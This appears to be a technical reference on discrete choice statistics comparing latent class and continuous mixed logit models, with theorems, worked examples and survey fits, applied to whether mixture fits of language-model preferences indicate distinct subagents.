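# Discrete latent classes versus continuous preference heterogeneity in mixed logit models, and what a mixture fit to AI choices shows

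## What are mixed logit and latent class models?

Discrete choice models are statistical models of how a chooser picks one option from a finite list, such as ways of getting to work or electricity suppliers. Economists, transport planners and marketing researchers fit them to observed choices to learn how much each feature matters and to predict what people will pick when the options change. Researchers now also fit them to the answers of language models.

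Mixed logit is a discrete choice model in which the importance of each feature can vary from person to person or from occasion to occasion. A latent class model is a mixed logit that allows only a small number of distinct sets of priorities, called classes. A continuous mixed logit instead draws priorities from a continuous distribution, often a normal one. The two forms often fit the same choices about equally well, so it is hard to tell from a good fit whether the chooser's priorities fall into classes or vary continuously.

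### One choice

Take a commuter who can drive or take the bus. Each option has attributes, say its travel time and its cost. The models give each option a utility, a number for how attractive it is to the chooser, and assume that the chooser takes the option with the highest one. The researcher cannot see everything that matters to the commuter, so Train (2003), in *Logit*, splits the utility of option $j$ into a part that the researcher knows up to some parameters and a part that the researcher treats as random:

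$$U_j = \beta \cdot x_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $x_j$ lists the attributes of option $j$, $\beta$ lists the weight of each attribute, and $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise. A random utility model is any model in which utility is partly random and the chooser takes the option with the highest utility.

The logit model adds an assumption about the noise: the terms are independent of each other and follow the same extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution, a skewed, single-peaked curve that statisticians know from the study of maxima. With that curve the probability of choosing option $i$ has a simple form:

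$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \cdot x_j}}$$

If the known part of the car's utility is 1 higher than the bus's, the commuter drives 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. The formula came before this derivation. Luce reached it in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities alone, and according to Train, McFadden first showed in 1974 that the formula also implies extreme-value noise.

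When there are only two options and no list of attributes, one can give each item $i$ a single score $\theta_i$ in place of $\beta \cdot x_i$. The result is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

The scores do the job of the weights here, one per item, and put all the items in a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, start from this formula when they model which of two jokes a language model calls funnier, or which of two people it would sacrifice in a car accident. (They use "random utility model" more narrowly than most economists do, for models whose noise terms are independent and identically distributed. Under the wider definition above, the mixtures described below are random utility models too.)

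Choices do not fully determine utilities. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) describes two redundancies. Adding the same constant to every option's utility changes no choice probability, so only differences in utility between options matter. Multiplying all the utilities and the noise by the same factor also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the data determine the weights only relative to the size of the noise. For example, a commuter who cares twice as much about time and cost has the same choice probabilities as one who cares the ordinary amount and chooses with half the noise. When estimated weights differ between choosers, some of the difference may therefore come from how erratically they choose rather than from what they want.

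The logit formula also restricts how choice probabilities can change when options are added or removed. The ratio of two options' probabilities is $e^{\beta \cdot x_i - \beta \cdot x_j}$, because the denominators cancel, so it doesn't depend on any other option. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. The standard example of the problem it causes, which Betancourt also uses, involves a car and two buses. Suppose commuters split evenly between a car and a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Under the logit model, the ratio of car to blue bus must stay at 1, and the two buses must be equally popular, so each option gets one third of the commuters. The model therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to a bus. That could be right if the extra bus shortened the wait or freed up seats. Otherwise, one would expect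 the drivers to keep driving and the bus riders to split between the two buses.

### Averaging over weights

Mixed logit drops the assumption that one set of weights produced all the choices. It averages the logit formula over a distribution of weights, the mixing distribution $G$:

$$P(i) = \int \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \cdot x_j}} \, dG(\beta)$$

Latent class models fall under the same formula, as McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, say directly after stating it. (MNL stands for multinomial logit, the logit model with any number of options.) Their $G$ may be a continuous family such as the normal, or it may put all its probability on a finite number of points, and in the finite case the model goes by the name of latent class. Writing $L(i \mid \beta)$ for the logit probability at weights $\beta$, the two cases are:

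$$\text{latent class: } P(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, L(i \mid \beta_k) \qquad\qquad \text{continuous: } P(i) = \int L(i \mid \beta)\, f(\beta)\, d\beta$$

In a latent class model, the researcher picks the number of classes $K$ and estimates each class's weights $\beta_k$ and share $\pi_k$. In a continuous mixed logit, the researcher picks the shape of the density $f$ and estimates its parameters, such as the mean and spread of a normal distribution. The shape is an assumption, and *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit* (Revelt and Train, 1999) tries several on the same survey of electricity customers, including normal, uniform and triangular distributions. Neither model obviously needs fewer parameters. With four attributes, two classes take 9 parameters (two sets of four weights and one share), while a normal distribution takes 8 if the weights vary independently and 14 if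 they may be correlated.

The integral in the continuous case generally has no exact solution. Revelt and Train draw many values of $\beta$ at random from $f$, compute the logit probability at each and take the average, so in practice the continuous model is also computed as an average over a finite set of points. The amount of computation required limited the method's use for a long time. Train (2012), in *Mixed Logit*, traces the method to two 1980 studies of car demand, which could compute the integral because they used market shares and needed it only once for the whole market.

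In a latent class model, the class shares can depend on who is choosing, so that, for instance, income shifts the odds of belonging to each class. Sfeir, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component*, count this as an advantage of classes because it makes the differences between people easier to interpret, but they warn that a small number of classes may oversimplify those differences. They also describe hybrid models with two classes and a weight that varies continuously, which can represent a population with both separate groups and smooth variation.

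In the bus example, independence of irrelevant alternatives fails when choices are averaged over commuters with different preferences. Suppose half of the commuters favour the car by 3 units of utility and half favour the bus by 3. Overall they still split evenly between the car and the blue bus. When the red bus arrives, the logit formula still describes each half's choices but not the overall shares. The table adds a continuous version, in which the preference for the car over the bus follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

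| Model | Car, before the red bus | Car, after | Each bus, after | Ratio of car to blue bus, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 50% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Two classes (+3 and −3) | 50% | 47% | 27% | 1.75 |
| Normal (mean 0, s.d. 3) | 50% | 42% | 29% | 1.45 |

With two classes, the car loses about 3 percentage points to the red bus and the blue bus loses about 23. Most of the people who board the new bus were bus riders already, because a class that strongly prefers the car gives it little up to anything. In the algebra, each class has its own denominator, and the denominators no longer cancel when one average is divided by another. The continuous version moves in the same direction for the same reason. How far a mixture departs from the logit pattern depends on how much the weights differ, and Betancourt notes that the departure is not always large. (McFadden and Train go much further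 and prove that a suitable mixed logit can come as close as one likes to practically any random utility model, a result that the next section takes up.)

### Several choices by the same chooser

Most studies record more than one choice per person, and the researcher then has to decide whether a person keeps the same weights throughout. Let $P_{nt}(\beta)$ be the logit probability of the option that person $n$ actually picked on occasion $t$. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2026), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, set out the two possible likelihoods, that is, the two ways of computing the probability of the person's observed choices:

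$$\text{panel: } \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_{nt}(\beta)\, dG(\beta) \qquad\qquad \text{cross-sectional: } \prod_{t=1}^{T} \int P_{nt}(\beta)\, dG(\beta)$$

For a latent class model, the integral becomes a sum over classes weighted by their shares. The panel and cross-sectional likelihoods differ only in where the product over choices appears. In the panel likelihood, the product is inside the average, so each person draws one set of weights from $G$ and makes all $T$ choices with it. In the cross-sectional likelihood, the product is outside the average, as if the person drew a new set of weights before every choice.

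Hess and van Cranenburgh illustrate this with a population split evenly into two types. One type picks the first of two options with probability 0.9, and the other type picks it with probability 0.1. If a person of unknown type chooses once, both likelihoods give the first option a probability of 0.5. The probability that this person makes the same choice twice is 0.82 under the panel likelihood and 0.5 under the cross-sectional one. The relative gap widens quickly with more choices. The probability of picking the first option ten times in a row is about 0.17 under the panel likelihood and about 0.001 under the cross-sectional one. The two likelihoods are equal if everybody has the same weights or if each person chooses only once.

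Under the panel assumption, a person's choices are also evidence about their own weights. In the example, someone who picks the first option twice belongs to the 0.9 type with probability 0.99. Revelt and Train simulated customers whose weights had a variance of 1 across the population. For one of these customers, observing ten choices reduced the uncertainty about each weight to a variance of 0.33.

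### What keeps the same weights?

The choice unit is whatever a model assumes to have fixed weights over several choices. For human data it is nearly always a person, and even then the fixed weights are an assumption. Revelt and Train defend this assumption in a footnote, where they say that their respondents answered all the questions in one sitting, so it seems reasonable that their tastes did not change in between.

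The mixing distribution then describes differences between people. But nothing in the formula requires this. The same $G$ can describe one chooser whose weights shift from one occasion to the next, and this is how one would read it with the cross-sectional likelihood and a single chooser. Both kinds of variation can occur together, in which case each person has typical weights $\beta$ and each occasion adds a deviation $\gamma$ with its own distribution $H$:

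$$\int \prod_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \int P_{nt}(\beta + \gamma)\, dH(\gamma) \right] dG(\beta)$$

Hess and van Cranenburgh say that researchers rarely use models of this sort because the extra average inside the product makes them hard to estimate. McFadden and Train also allow a more modest reading, in which $G$ is just a flexible way to approximate choice probabilities and its points or curves need not correspond to anything in people's minds.

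The choice unit is much less clear for an AI system. It could be the whole language model, since the model's parameters do not change between questions, but then all of its answers would come from one logit with one set of weights, and there would be nothing to average over. A mixture only makes sense with a smaller unit, and there are several candidates.

A conversation is the closest match to Revelt and Train's single sitting, but the model reads its earlier answers before giving the next one. Its answers within a conversation might resemble each other because the weights stayed fixed, or because the model is following its earlier answers. Economists have the same problem when people's past purchases influence their later ones, an effect they call state dependence. Hess and van Cranenburgh describe separating state dependence from lasting differences in taste as a long-standing problem.

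The unit could also be a prompt, if each wording of the question has its own set of weights. Chawla and colleagues showed each model every pair of items in four wordings and both orders, for a total of eight conditions. If each condition had its own weights, the study would have many choices but only eight units per model, which is very few for estimating the shape of a distribution. Personas, the characters a prompt can tell a model to play, would provide as many units as the researcher writes, but the researcher's selection of characters would then shape the mixing distribution.

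Chawla and colleagues themselves use the smallest unit possible. Their model first draws a component $k$ (their word for a class) with probability $\pi_k$ and then applies that component's scores to the comparison at hand. Leaving aside a term for answers that amount to a coin flip, the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \, \frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}} + e^{\theta_{jk}}}$$

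with a new draw of $k$ for each comparison. So the components are coherent rankings, but the model does not require any of them to last beyond a single answer. Chawla and colleagues are careful on this point and claim only that language models behave *as if* such orderings generated their choices.

Each component of the mixture could be interpreted as a subagent, meaning a part of the system that has its own stable utility function and recurs as a unit across contexts and kinds of choice. The question for the rest of this reference is whether a mixture of a few classes that fits an AI system's choices well is evidence of distinct subagents, or only of variation, perhaps smooth, in the weights behind those choices.

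## Can mixed logit reproduce any random utility model?

McFadden and Train (2000) proved that a mixed logit can approximate almost any random utility model arbitrarily closely if the researcher can choose which functions of the attributes enter the utility. Many applied researchers use a fixed and fairly short list of attributes, and such an approximation is then often impossible. In *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, Chang, Narita and Saito (2026) derive the exact conditions under which it is possible. Both results hold whether the weights fall into classes or vary continuously.

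### McFadden and Train's theorem

In a random utility model, utility need not be a weighted sum of attributes plus separate noise for each option, as it is in the logit model. McFadden and Train write the utility of option $j$ as

$$U(z_j, s, \varepsilon_j, u)$$

where $z_j$ stands for the attributes of the option that the researcher observes, $s$ for the observed characteristics of the chooser (income, say), $\varepsilon_j$ for the option's unobserved attributes and $u$ for the chooser's unobserved tastes. $U$ can be curved, attributes can matter more in combination than alone, and the random parts can enter anywhere in the formula.

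The theorem is that for any tolerance, however small, there is a finite list of functions of $z$ and $s$, and a mixed logit with those functions as its attributes, whose choice probabilities all lie within the tolerance of the true ones. This holds for every observed type of chooser and every menu (set of available options). McFadden and Train call the conditions mild:

- The observed attributes and characteristics lie in a closed and bounded region, so that prices, for example, cannot run off to infinity.
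- Utility is bounded and continuous, so small changes in the option or the chooser make only small changes in utility. A shopper who always takes the cheapest item, and looks at quality only when two prices are exactly equal, breaks this condition.
- Ties have probability zero.
- There is an upper limit on the number of options in a menu, and all the options are distinct.

They also assume that options with similar observed attributes have similar distributions of unobserved ones, and the same for choosers.

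The proof is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose people differ in how sweet they like their tea, and someone whose ideal is $u$ spoons of sugar gets utility $-(z-u)^2$ from a cup with $z$ spoons. This isn't a weighted sum of attributes, but it becomes one after multiplying out the square:

$$-(z-u)^2 = 2u \cdot z \;-\; 1 \cdot z^2 \;-\; u^2$$

The last term is the same for every cup, so it doesn't affect the choice. The other terms form a weighted sum of the attributes $z$ and $z^2$, with weights $2u$ and $-1$. The first weight varies between people because $u$ does.

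Most utility functions aren't polynomials, but on a closed and bounded region a polynomial can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. Each term of that polynomial is the product of a part the researcher observes and a part they don't. As in the tea example, the observed parts become the attributes and the unobserved parts become the random weights.

This still lacks the extreme-value noise behind the logit formula. McFadden and Train add that noise, but so little that it rarely changes a choice. Let $k$ be a large number.

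1. Because ties have probability zero, one can pick $k$ so large that the utilities of any two options almost always differ by at least $3/k$.
2. Choose a polynomial that stays within $1/k$ of the true utility everywhere. Whenever the true gap between two options is at least $3/k$, the polynomial puts them in the same order, with a gap of at least $1/k$.
3. Add independent extreme-value noise, divided by $k^2$, to the polynomial utility of each option. To reverse a gap of $1/k$, one noise draw must exceed the other by more than $k$ before the division. This happens with probability $1/(1+e^{k})$, which is about 0.00005 when $k$ is 10.
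4. Multiply all the utilities by $k^2$. No choice changes, the noise is back at its standard size, and the result is a mixed logit with very large weights.

The original model and the mixed logit pick different options only when there is a near-tie or a reversal, and increasing $k$ makes both arbitrarily rare. A mixed logit never gives an option a probability of exactly zero, so the match is only approximate.

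In this construction, almost all the randomness in the choices comes from the mixing distribution, and the logit noise adds only slight smoothing. McFadden and Train note that other noise, such as normal noise, would also work but take more computation. The theorem extends to repeated choices by the same person if one treats each sequence of choices as a single option.

### What the theorem leaves open

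McFadden and Train acknowledge that they have no guide to how many polynomial terms are needed to reach a given tolerance, or to which mixing distributions would reach it with few parameters. But they cite simulation studies in which simple distributions, including latent class models with few classes, captured quite complex patterns.

The other limit is in estimation, because a researcher may not be able to find a good approximation from data even if one exists. Different parameter values may imply the same or nearly the same choice probabilities, and then the model is not identified. McFadden and Train had a similar problem in their own application, a survey in which 4,654 people each chose among six vehicles, some of them electric or gas-powered. A mixed logit with random weights on six attributes had a log-likelihood of −7358.9, against −7375.3 with four random weights and −7391.8 for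 a plain logit (higher is better). They then found several other combinations of random weights that fitted as well or slightly better, some involving attributes that their own selection test had excluded. They attribute this to the inherent difficulty of inferring the structure of unobserved utility from choices, but say the model may also have lacked some observed variables.

The estimated weights can also grow without limit. Suppose tea drinkers choose only by $-(z-u)^2$, and the researcher has the right attributes and the right distribution of $u$. The logit noise in the model is then pure error, and shrinking it always improves the fit. Shrinking the noise is equivalent to scaling up the weights, so no finite set of weights is best. McFadden and Train think this is rarely a practical problem, because any real specification misses something that the noise can account for.

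### When the list of attributes is fixed

Suppose the tea shop offers three cups, with 0, 1 and 2 spoons of sugar, and the researcher includes only the number of spoons in the model, not its square. The utility of a cup is then $\beta$ times the number of spoons. Someone with a positive $\beta$ ranks the cups 2, 1, 0, and someone with a negative $\beta$ ranks them 0, 1, 2, so no value of $\beta$ puts the one-spoon cup first.

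The noise helps only a little. The logit probability of the one-spoon cup is

$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{1 + e^{\beta} + e^{2\beta}} = \frac{1}{e^{-\beta} + 1 + e^{\beta}}$$

The logit probability of choosing the one-spoon cup is largest at $\beta = 0$, where it equals one third. Mixed logit averages this probability over $\beta$, so no mixing distribution can give the cup a share above one third. If everyone wants exactly one spoon, the cup's true share is 1, and the model understates it by at least two thirds.

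Researchers often deal with this by giving each option its own constant, called a fixed effect, which stands for whatever makes the option attractive beyond its listed attributes. On a single menu, a plain logit whose constants are the logarithms of the observed shares reproduces those shares exactly, without mixing. Shares on one menu therefore cannot show that people differ in their weights.

But the constants are the same for everybody. Suppose half of the tea drinkers rank the cups 1, 0, 2 and the other half rank them 2, 0, 1, which is the reverse order. Give the zero-spoon cup a constant of 0 and the other two constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. Leaving the noise aside, the first half need weights with $\beta + c_1 > 0 > 2\beta + c_2$, and the second half need weights with $2\beta + c_2 > 0 > \beta + c_1$. Solving for $\beta$ gives

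$$-c_1 < \beta < -c_2/2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -c_2/2 < \beta < -c_1$$

The first condition requires $-c_1$ to be smaller than $-c_2/2$, and the second requires it to be larger. No constants satisfy both.

Chang and colleagues give an exact condition for avoiding this kind of failure. Their result covers a finite set of items $J$, each with a vector of $K$ attributes, and any collection of menus that includes at least every pair and every triple of items. Mixed logits can approximate every random utility model on all of these menus at once if and only if the attribute vectors are *affinely independent*, meaning that no item's vector equals a weighted sum of the other items' vectors with weights that add up to 1 (negative weights are allowed). The one-spoon cup violates this condition because 1 is half of 0 plus half of 2.

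On a line, two points can be affinely independent but three cannot. In a plane the limit is three points, and in ordinary space it is four. So the condition requires

$$K \geq |J| - 1$$

and if $K$ is that large, the condition holds except by coincidence. Chang and colleagues warn that such coincidences can arise when attributes take only the values zero and one, in which case one has to check the vectors themselves. If the condition fails, changing the mixing distribution or the constants doesn't help, and neither does replacing the extreme-value noise with normal noise. Their theorem covers these other kinds of noise as well.

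The proof works through rankings. On a finite set of items, every random utility model amounts to a probability distribution over strict rankings, so a model that can approximate all of them must cope with populations in which everyone has the same ranking. Such a population chooses its favourite from every menu with probability 1. An average of probabilities is close to 1 only if nearly all the probabilities in it are close to 1, so a mixture can approach a unanimous ranking only if a single logit can. A single logit can do it if some set of weights puts the items in that order, since multiplying those weights by a large number makes the noise negligible. Chang and colleagues show that weights exist for every ranking exactly when the vectors are affinely independent. (That is the argument without constants. With constants, the unreachable populations are those that mix a ranking with its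 reverse, as in the tea shop.)

This is consistent with McFadden and Train's theorem, because adding polynomial terms raises $K$. If the researcher enters both the number of spoons and its square, the three cups have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). These do not lie on one line, so every ranking of the cups is possible.

Economists don't always use separate terms for averages over linear utility functions and averages over utility functions of any form. In *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026) call the first "random coefficients logit" and the second "mixed logit". They also point out that random coefficients logit doesn't cover all random utility behaviour unless there are few alternatives relative to the number of dimensions that describe them.

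### Four DVDs

To see how much the condition matters in practice, Chang and colleagues took four products from a data set on DVD sales and described them by two attributes, the price per disc and the number of helpful votes on reviews. The condition requires at least three attributes for four products, so it fails here. Weighting the two attributes can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings.

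Two weights define a direction in a plane, and they rank the products by how far each one lies in that direction. As the direction turns through a full circle, each pair of products changes order twice. Four products make six pairs, so the order changes twelve times, which gives twelve rankings, half of the 24 possible.

The four products also form a quadrilateral in this plane, with products 1 and 3 at opposite corners and products 2 and 4 at the other two. The two corners that lie furthest in any direction are always neighbours, so no weights make product 1 the favourite and product 3 the second choice. This limits what the model can predict when a product disappears. If product 1 goes off the market, at most 13.8% of all buyers can move to product 3, and if product 2 goes, at most 11.1% can move to product 4. Between neighbouring corners the maximum is 100% or just under. (These figures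 are for models without constants. With free constants any single one of these shifts is possible.)

Chang and colleagues give an example of a shop that this could mislead. The shop sells products 1, 2 and 3, and option 4 now means buying nothing. Half of the customers rank the options 3, 4, 1, 2, a quarter rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, and the last quarter rank them 2, 4, 3, 1. Product 3 earns the most and product 2 the least, and the shop has to drop either product 1 or product 2. If it drops product 1, a quarter of all customers will switch to product 3. If it drops product 2, a quarter will buy nothing instead. The linear model can't predict either shift at its full size, so the manager may well drop product 2.

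They also measured how close the best linear mixed logit comes to each of the twelve unreachable rankings, averaging over all menus. On a scale from 0 to about 1.41, the errors ran from 0.39 to 0.69. For comparison, a model that gave half the probability to one wrong option in every menu with more than one option would have an error of about 0.61. Adding the squares and the product of the two attributes reduced the errors to zero. Adding constants helped less, leaving errors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for populations split evenly between an unreachable ranking and its reverse. With ten DVDs and three attributes, all 100 rankings that they drew at random still had errors between 0.3 and 0.7.

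These numbers describe hypothetical populations, and actual DVD buyers may not hold the rankings that the model misses. If nobody prefers to pay more for the same thing, for example, the model doesn't need to represent people who do. Chang and colleagues therefore give a second version of the theorem, in which the researcher first rules out unreasonable rankings. If some set of weights produces each remaining ranking, mixed logits can approximate any population made up of those rankings. Chang and colleagues also caution against just adding more attributes, since this can make predictions worse when data are limited.

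### Finitely many classes are enough

The condition is easy to meet if every item has its own score and the scores can differ between classes. This amounts to giving each item a private yes/no attribute ("is this item 3?"). No item's vector is then a combination of the others, because each has a 1 where all the others have a 0. Unlike a constant, a private attribute has a weight that can vary across the population. Chang and colleagues remark in a footnote that if constants could vary in this way, one could trivially replicate any random utility model.

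The Bradley–Terry mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models' choices is of this kind, since each component has its own score for every item. With enough components, such a mixture can approximate any distribution over rankings of the items. One way is to give each ranking its own class, with a size equal to the ranking's share and scores that fall by 10 from each item to the next. Within a class, each item is then chosen over the one below it with probability 0.99995.

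This recipe can take as many classes as there are rankings, which for ten items is over three million. A theorem of Carathéodory's brings the number down. In two dimensions, it says that every point inside a polygon also lies inside (or on the edge of) a triangle formed by three of the polygon's corners. In $d$ dimensions, $d + 1$ points are enough. Here a "point" is the complete list of choice probabilities on all the menus that one cares about. A menu $D$ with $|D|$ options contributes $|D| - 1$ free numbers to the list, because its probabilities add up to 1. The number of classes that one needs is therefore at most

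$$1 + \sum_{D} (|D| - 1)$$

For four items, the six pairs contribute 6, the four triples contribute 8 and the full menu contributes 3, for a total of 17, so 18 classes are enough. Chang and colleagues used 18 classes in one of their two methods for computing the DVD errors. The table shows how the bound grows for data on every menu and for pairwise choices only.

| Items | Possible rankings | Classes that suffice, all menus | Classes that suffice, pairs only |
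|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 11 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 4,098 | 46 |

These upper limits concern what is possible in principle, but a particular data set may need far fewer classes.

The same argument applies when the mixing distribution is continuous and when affine independence fails. Any mixed logit is an average of logits, so on a finite set of menus some latent class model has exactly the same choice probabilities. For the commuters in the bus example whose preference for the car follows a normal distribution, a latent class model with at most six classes matches all the choice probabilities on every menu made up of the car and the two buses. Repeated choices increase the number of classes that may be needed, but that number is still finite. Ten two-way choices by the same person have 1,024 possible sequences, so no more than 1,024 classes are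 needed to match the probabilities of all of them.

A continuous distribution can also approximate discrete classes. Replacing each class with a sufficiently narrow normal distribution centred on its weights changes the choice probabilities by an arbitrarily small amount. So if $G$ can have any shape, discrete and continuous mixing distributions can approximate the same choice probabilities, and the approximation theorems give no reason to prefer one to the other. A fitted model with two classes, or with a single normal distribution, is much more restrictive, and either may fit a given population badly.

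Sandomirskiy and colleagues show that the only rules for predicting choices that meet three conditions are averages of linear logits over some distribution of weights. The first condition is that an option at least as good as another in every dimension has at least as high a probability of being chosen. The second is that tiny changes in the outcomes make only tiny changes in the probabilities. The third is about two decisions whose outcomes simply add up, such as, in their example, a rideshare driver's choice of one trip now and another later. The predicted probabilities for the first trip must be the same whether the analyst models that choice alone or together with the second. The distribution of weights can be discrete or continuous, so this result also gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

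If a mixture with enough classes fits an AI system's choices well, this would therefore show only that the choices are close to those of some random utility model. The classes need not correspond to anything in the system, since a continuous distribution of weights could match the same probabilities.

### Choices that no mixture can fit

Some choice patterns are impossible under any random utility model, so no mixed logit can reproduce them, whatever its attributes and mixing distribution. One example is an added option that raises another option's share. Suppose 40% of customers choose plan A when the alternative is plan B, and 60% choose plan A after the company adds plan C. In a random utility model, anyone who picks A out of all three would also pick A over B alone, so the share of A cannot rise. The logit formula also rules this out. For any fixed weights, a new option adds a positive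 term to the denominator and so lowers the probability of every other option, and averaging the probabilities over the weights preserves this decrease.

Testing for this requires menus of different sizes. Chawla and colleagues' data consist of pairwise comparisons, which can conflict with random utility only if the choice probabilities for different pairs are jointly inconsistent with it.

A researcher can avoid the restriction by letting an option's utility depend on what else is on the menu. McFadden and Train mention one such model, called "mother logit", in which each option's score may depend on the attributes of all the options. It can approximate choice behaviour that no random utility model allows. Chang and colleagues show that if every item may have a different constant in every menu, a model without any mixing can fit any choice probabilities. But such a model can't predict choices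 from a new menu until the researcher chooses constants for it.

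## Why do a few classes and a continuous spread of weights look alike?

The logit formula changes smoothly with the weights, so its average over a mixing distribution depends mostly on a few summary numbers, such as the distribution's mean and variance. Two or three classes can often match those numbers. Researchers also find classes so often because, when the mixing distribution can take any shape, the one that fits the data best is generally a finite list of points, even when the true weights vary continuously.

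### Matching moments

Take two options that differ by $x$ in a single attribute, and let the weight $\beta$ of that attribute vary. Write $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ for the logit curve. Someone with weight $\beta$ then picks the option with more of the attribute with probability $\sigma(x\beta)$. If the weights have mean $m$, a Taylor expansion around the mean gives the average probability as approximately

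$$P(x) \approx \sigma(xm) + \frac{x^2}{2}\,\sigma''(xm)\,\mu_2 + \frac{x^3}{6}\,\sigma'''(xm)\,\mu_3 + \frac{x^4}{24}\,\sigma''''(xm)\,\mu_4$$

where $\mu_r$ is the average of $(\beta - m)^r$. Statisticians call these averages the central moments of the distribution. $\mu_2$ is the variance, $\mu_3$ measures how lopsided the distribution is, and $\mu_4$ depends heavily on its tails. The mixing distribution enters the formula only through its mean and these moments, and when $x$ times the spread of the weights is small, the later terms hardly matter. With a mean and variance of 1 and $x = 1$, for example, the mean alone gives a probability of 0.731, and the variance term lowers it to 0.686. All the other features of the distribution together add only 0.005 for the two-class distribution below and 0.011 for the normal one. (One should stop after a few terms, because for a normal distribution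 the infinite series doesn't converge.)

A model with $K$ classes has $K$ positions and $K$ shares. The shares must add up to 1, which leaves $2K - 1$ free numbers, enough to match the first $2K - 1$ moments of a continuous distribution. Numerical analysts use the same method, called Gaussian quadrature, to compute integrals. Because the moments agree, any polynomial of degree up to $2K - 1$ has the same average over the $K$ classes as over the continuous distribution. The logit curve isn't a polynomial, but a polynomial can follow it closely over a limited range. If some polynomial of that degree stays within $\delta$ of the curve over the whole range of the weights, the choice probabilities from the two models differ by at most $2\delta$.

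Two classes with equal shares and weights 0 and 2 match the mean, variance and third moment of a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, but their fourth central moment is 1 instead of 3. Three classes, with a share of 2/3 at weight 1 and a share of 1/6 at each of $1 \pm \sqrt{3}$ (about −0.73 and 2.73), match every moment up to the fifth. Their sixth central moment is 9 instead of 15.

The table compares the predictions. The last two columns show how many answers to that one question are needed for the gap from the normal model to equal two standard errors of the observed share. If each answer comes from a fresh draw of the weight, this number is $4p(1-p)$ divided by the square of the gap, where $p$ is the probability under the normal model.

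| $x$ | Two classes | Three classes | Normal | Answers to detect two classes | Answers to detect three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.616 | 4.7 million | 700 million |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.698 | 0.697 | 21,000 | 550,000 |
| 2 | 0.741 | 0.784 | 0.775 | 600 | 8,100 |

At $x = 1$, it takes about 21,000 answers to the same question to distinguish weights of 0 or 2 from normally distributed weights. At $x = 2$, 600 answers are enough, because the higher moments of the weights matter more and make the gap between the predicted choice probabilities more than five times as wide.

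In practice the two models would be even harder to tell apart, because a researcher would fit the class weights to the data instead of fixing them at 0 and 2. Suppose the weights really are normal and the researcher asks the questions with $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. Two equal classes with weights of about 0.16 and 1.76 give choice probabilities of 0.697 and 0.775, the same as the normal model to three decimals. Both models also give 0.806 at $x = 3$, a question that wasn't used to fit the classes. At $x = 0.5$ the classes give 0.613 and the normal model gives 0.616, a difference that takes over 100,000 answers to detect. These classes have a variance of only 0.64, so the best-fitting classes need not have the same variance as the distribution they approximate.

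The two models' predictions diverge when $x$ is large. Both classes have positive weights, so the latent class model's predicted share keeps rising towards 1. A normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 gives 16% of draws a negative weight, so its predicted share levels off at 84%. At $x = 10$, the latent class model predicts 0.916 and the normal model predicts 0.837.

More attributes mean more moments to match. Reproducing just the means and variances of seven independent weights takes at least eight classes, because fewer than eight points in seven dimensions leave some direction with no variation. Fourteen classes with equal shares are enough to match all moments up to the third. Each weight has a pair of these classes, one about 2.6 standard deviations above its mean and one the same distance below.

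### Normals standing in for classes

Narrow normal distributions can also stand in for classes, and they need not be extremely narrow. Suppose the true weights are 0 and 2 with equal shares, and replace each class with a normal distribution centred on its weight with a standard deviation of 0.1. At $x = 1$ the choice probability falls from 0.6904 to 0.6902, and detecting the change would take about 21 million answers. At $x = 2$ it would take even more.

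These narrow normals are technically continuous, but the population still consists of two separate groups. So for the question of subagents, whether the mixing distribution has well-separated humps matters more than whether it has a density. A single broad normal has only one hump, but it can be hard to distinguish from two classes, as the table shows.

### Classes and normals on the same survey

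In *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, Train (2008) fitted both kinds of model to a survey of 508 people in Southern California who had recently bought a new car. Each respondent saw ten sets of three vehicles, their own car and two alternative-fuel vehicles, and named the best and worst in each set. The models had seven weights, including those for purchase price, fuel cost, driving radius and whether the vehicle was the respondent's own conventional car.

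Latent class models with many classes are hard to estimate directly, so Train used the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two easier tasks:

1. Start with a guess at each class's weights and share. The guesses must differ between classes, or the algorithm will keep all the classes identical.
2. For each respondent, use their choices to compute the probability that they belong to each class.
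3. For each class, fit an ordinary logit to everyone's choices, counting each respondent in proportion to their probability of belonging to that class. Set the class's share to the average of those probabilities.
4. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the estimates settle.

The table lists some of the fits. The AIC and BIC penalise a model for each parameter, the BIC more heavily, and lower scores are better. Train reports both scores for the classes, and the values for the normals come from the same formulas.

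| Mixing distribution | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One normal, independent weights | 14 | −6317.9 | 12,664 | 12,723 |
| 8 classes | 63 | −6253.9 | 12,634 | 12,900 |
| 9 classes | 71 | −6230.4 | 12,603 | 12,903 |
| Two normals, correlated weights | 71 | −6230.9 | 12,604 | 12,904 |
| 25 classes | 199 | −5990.7 | 12,379 | 13,221 |

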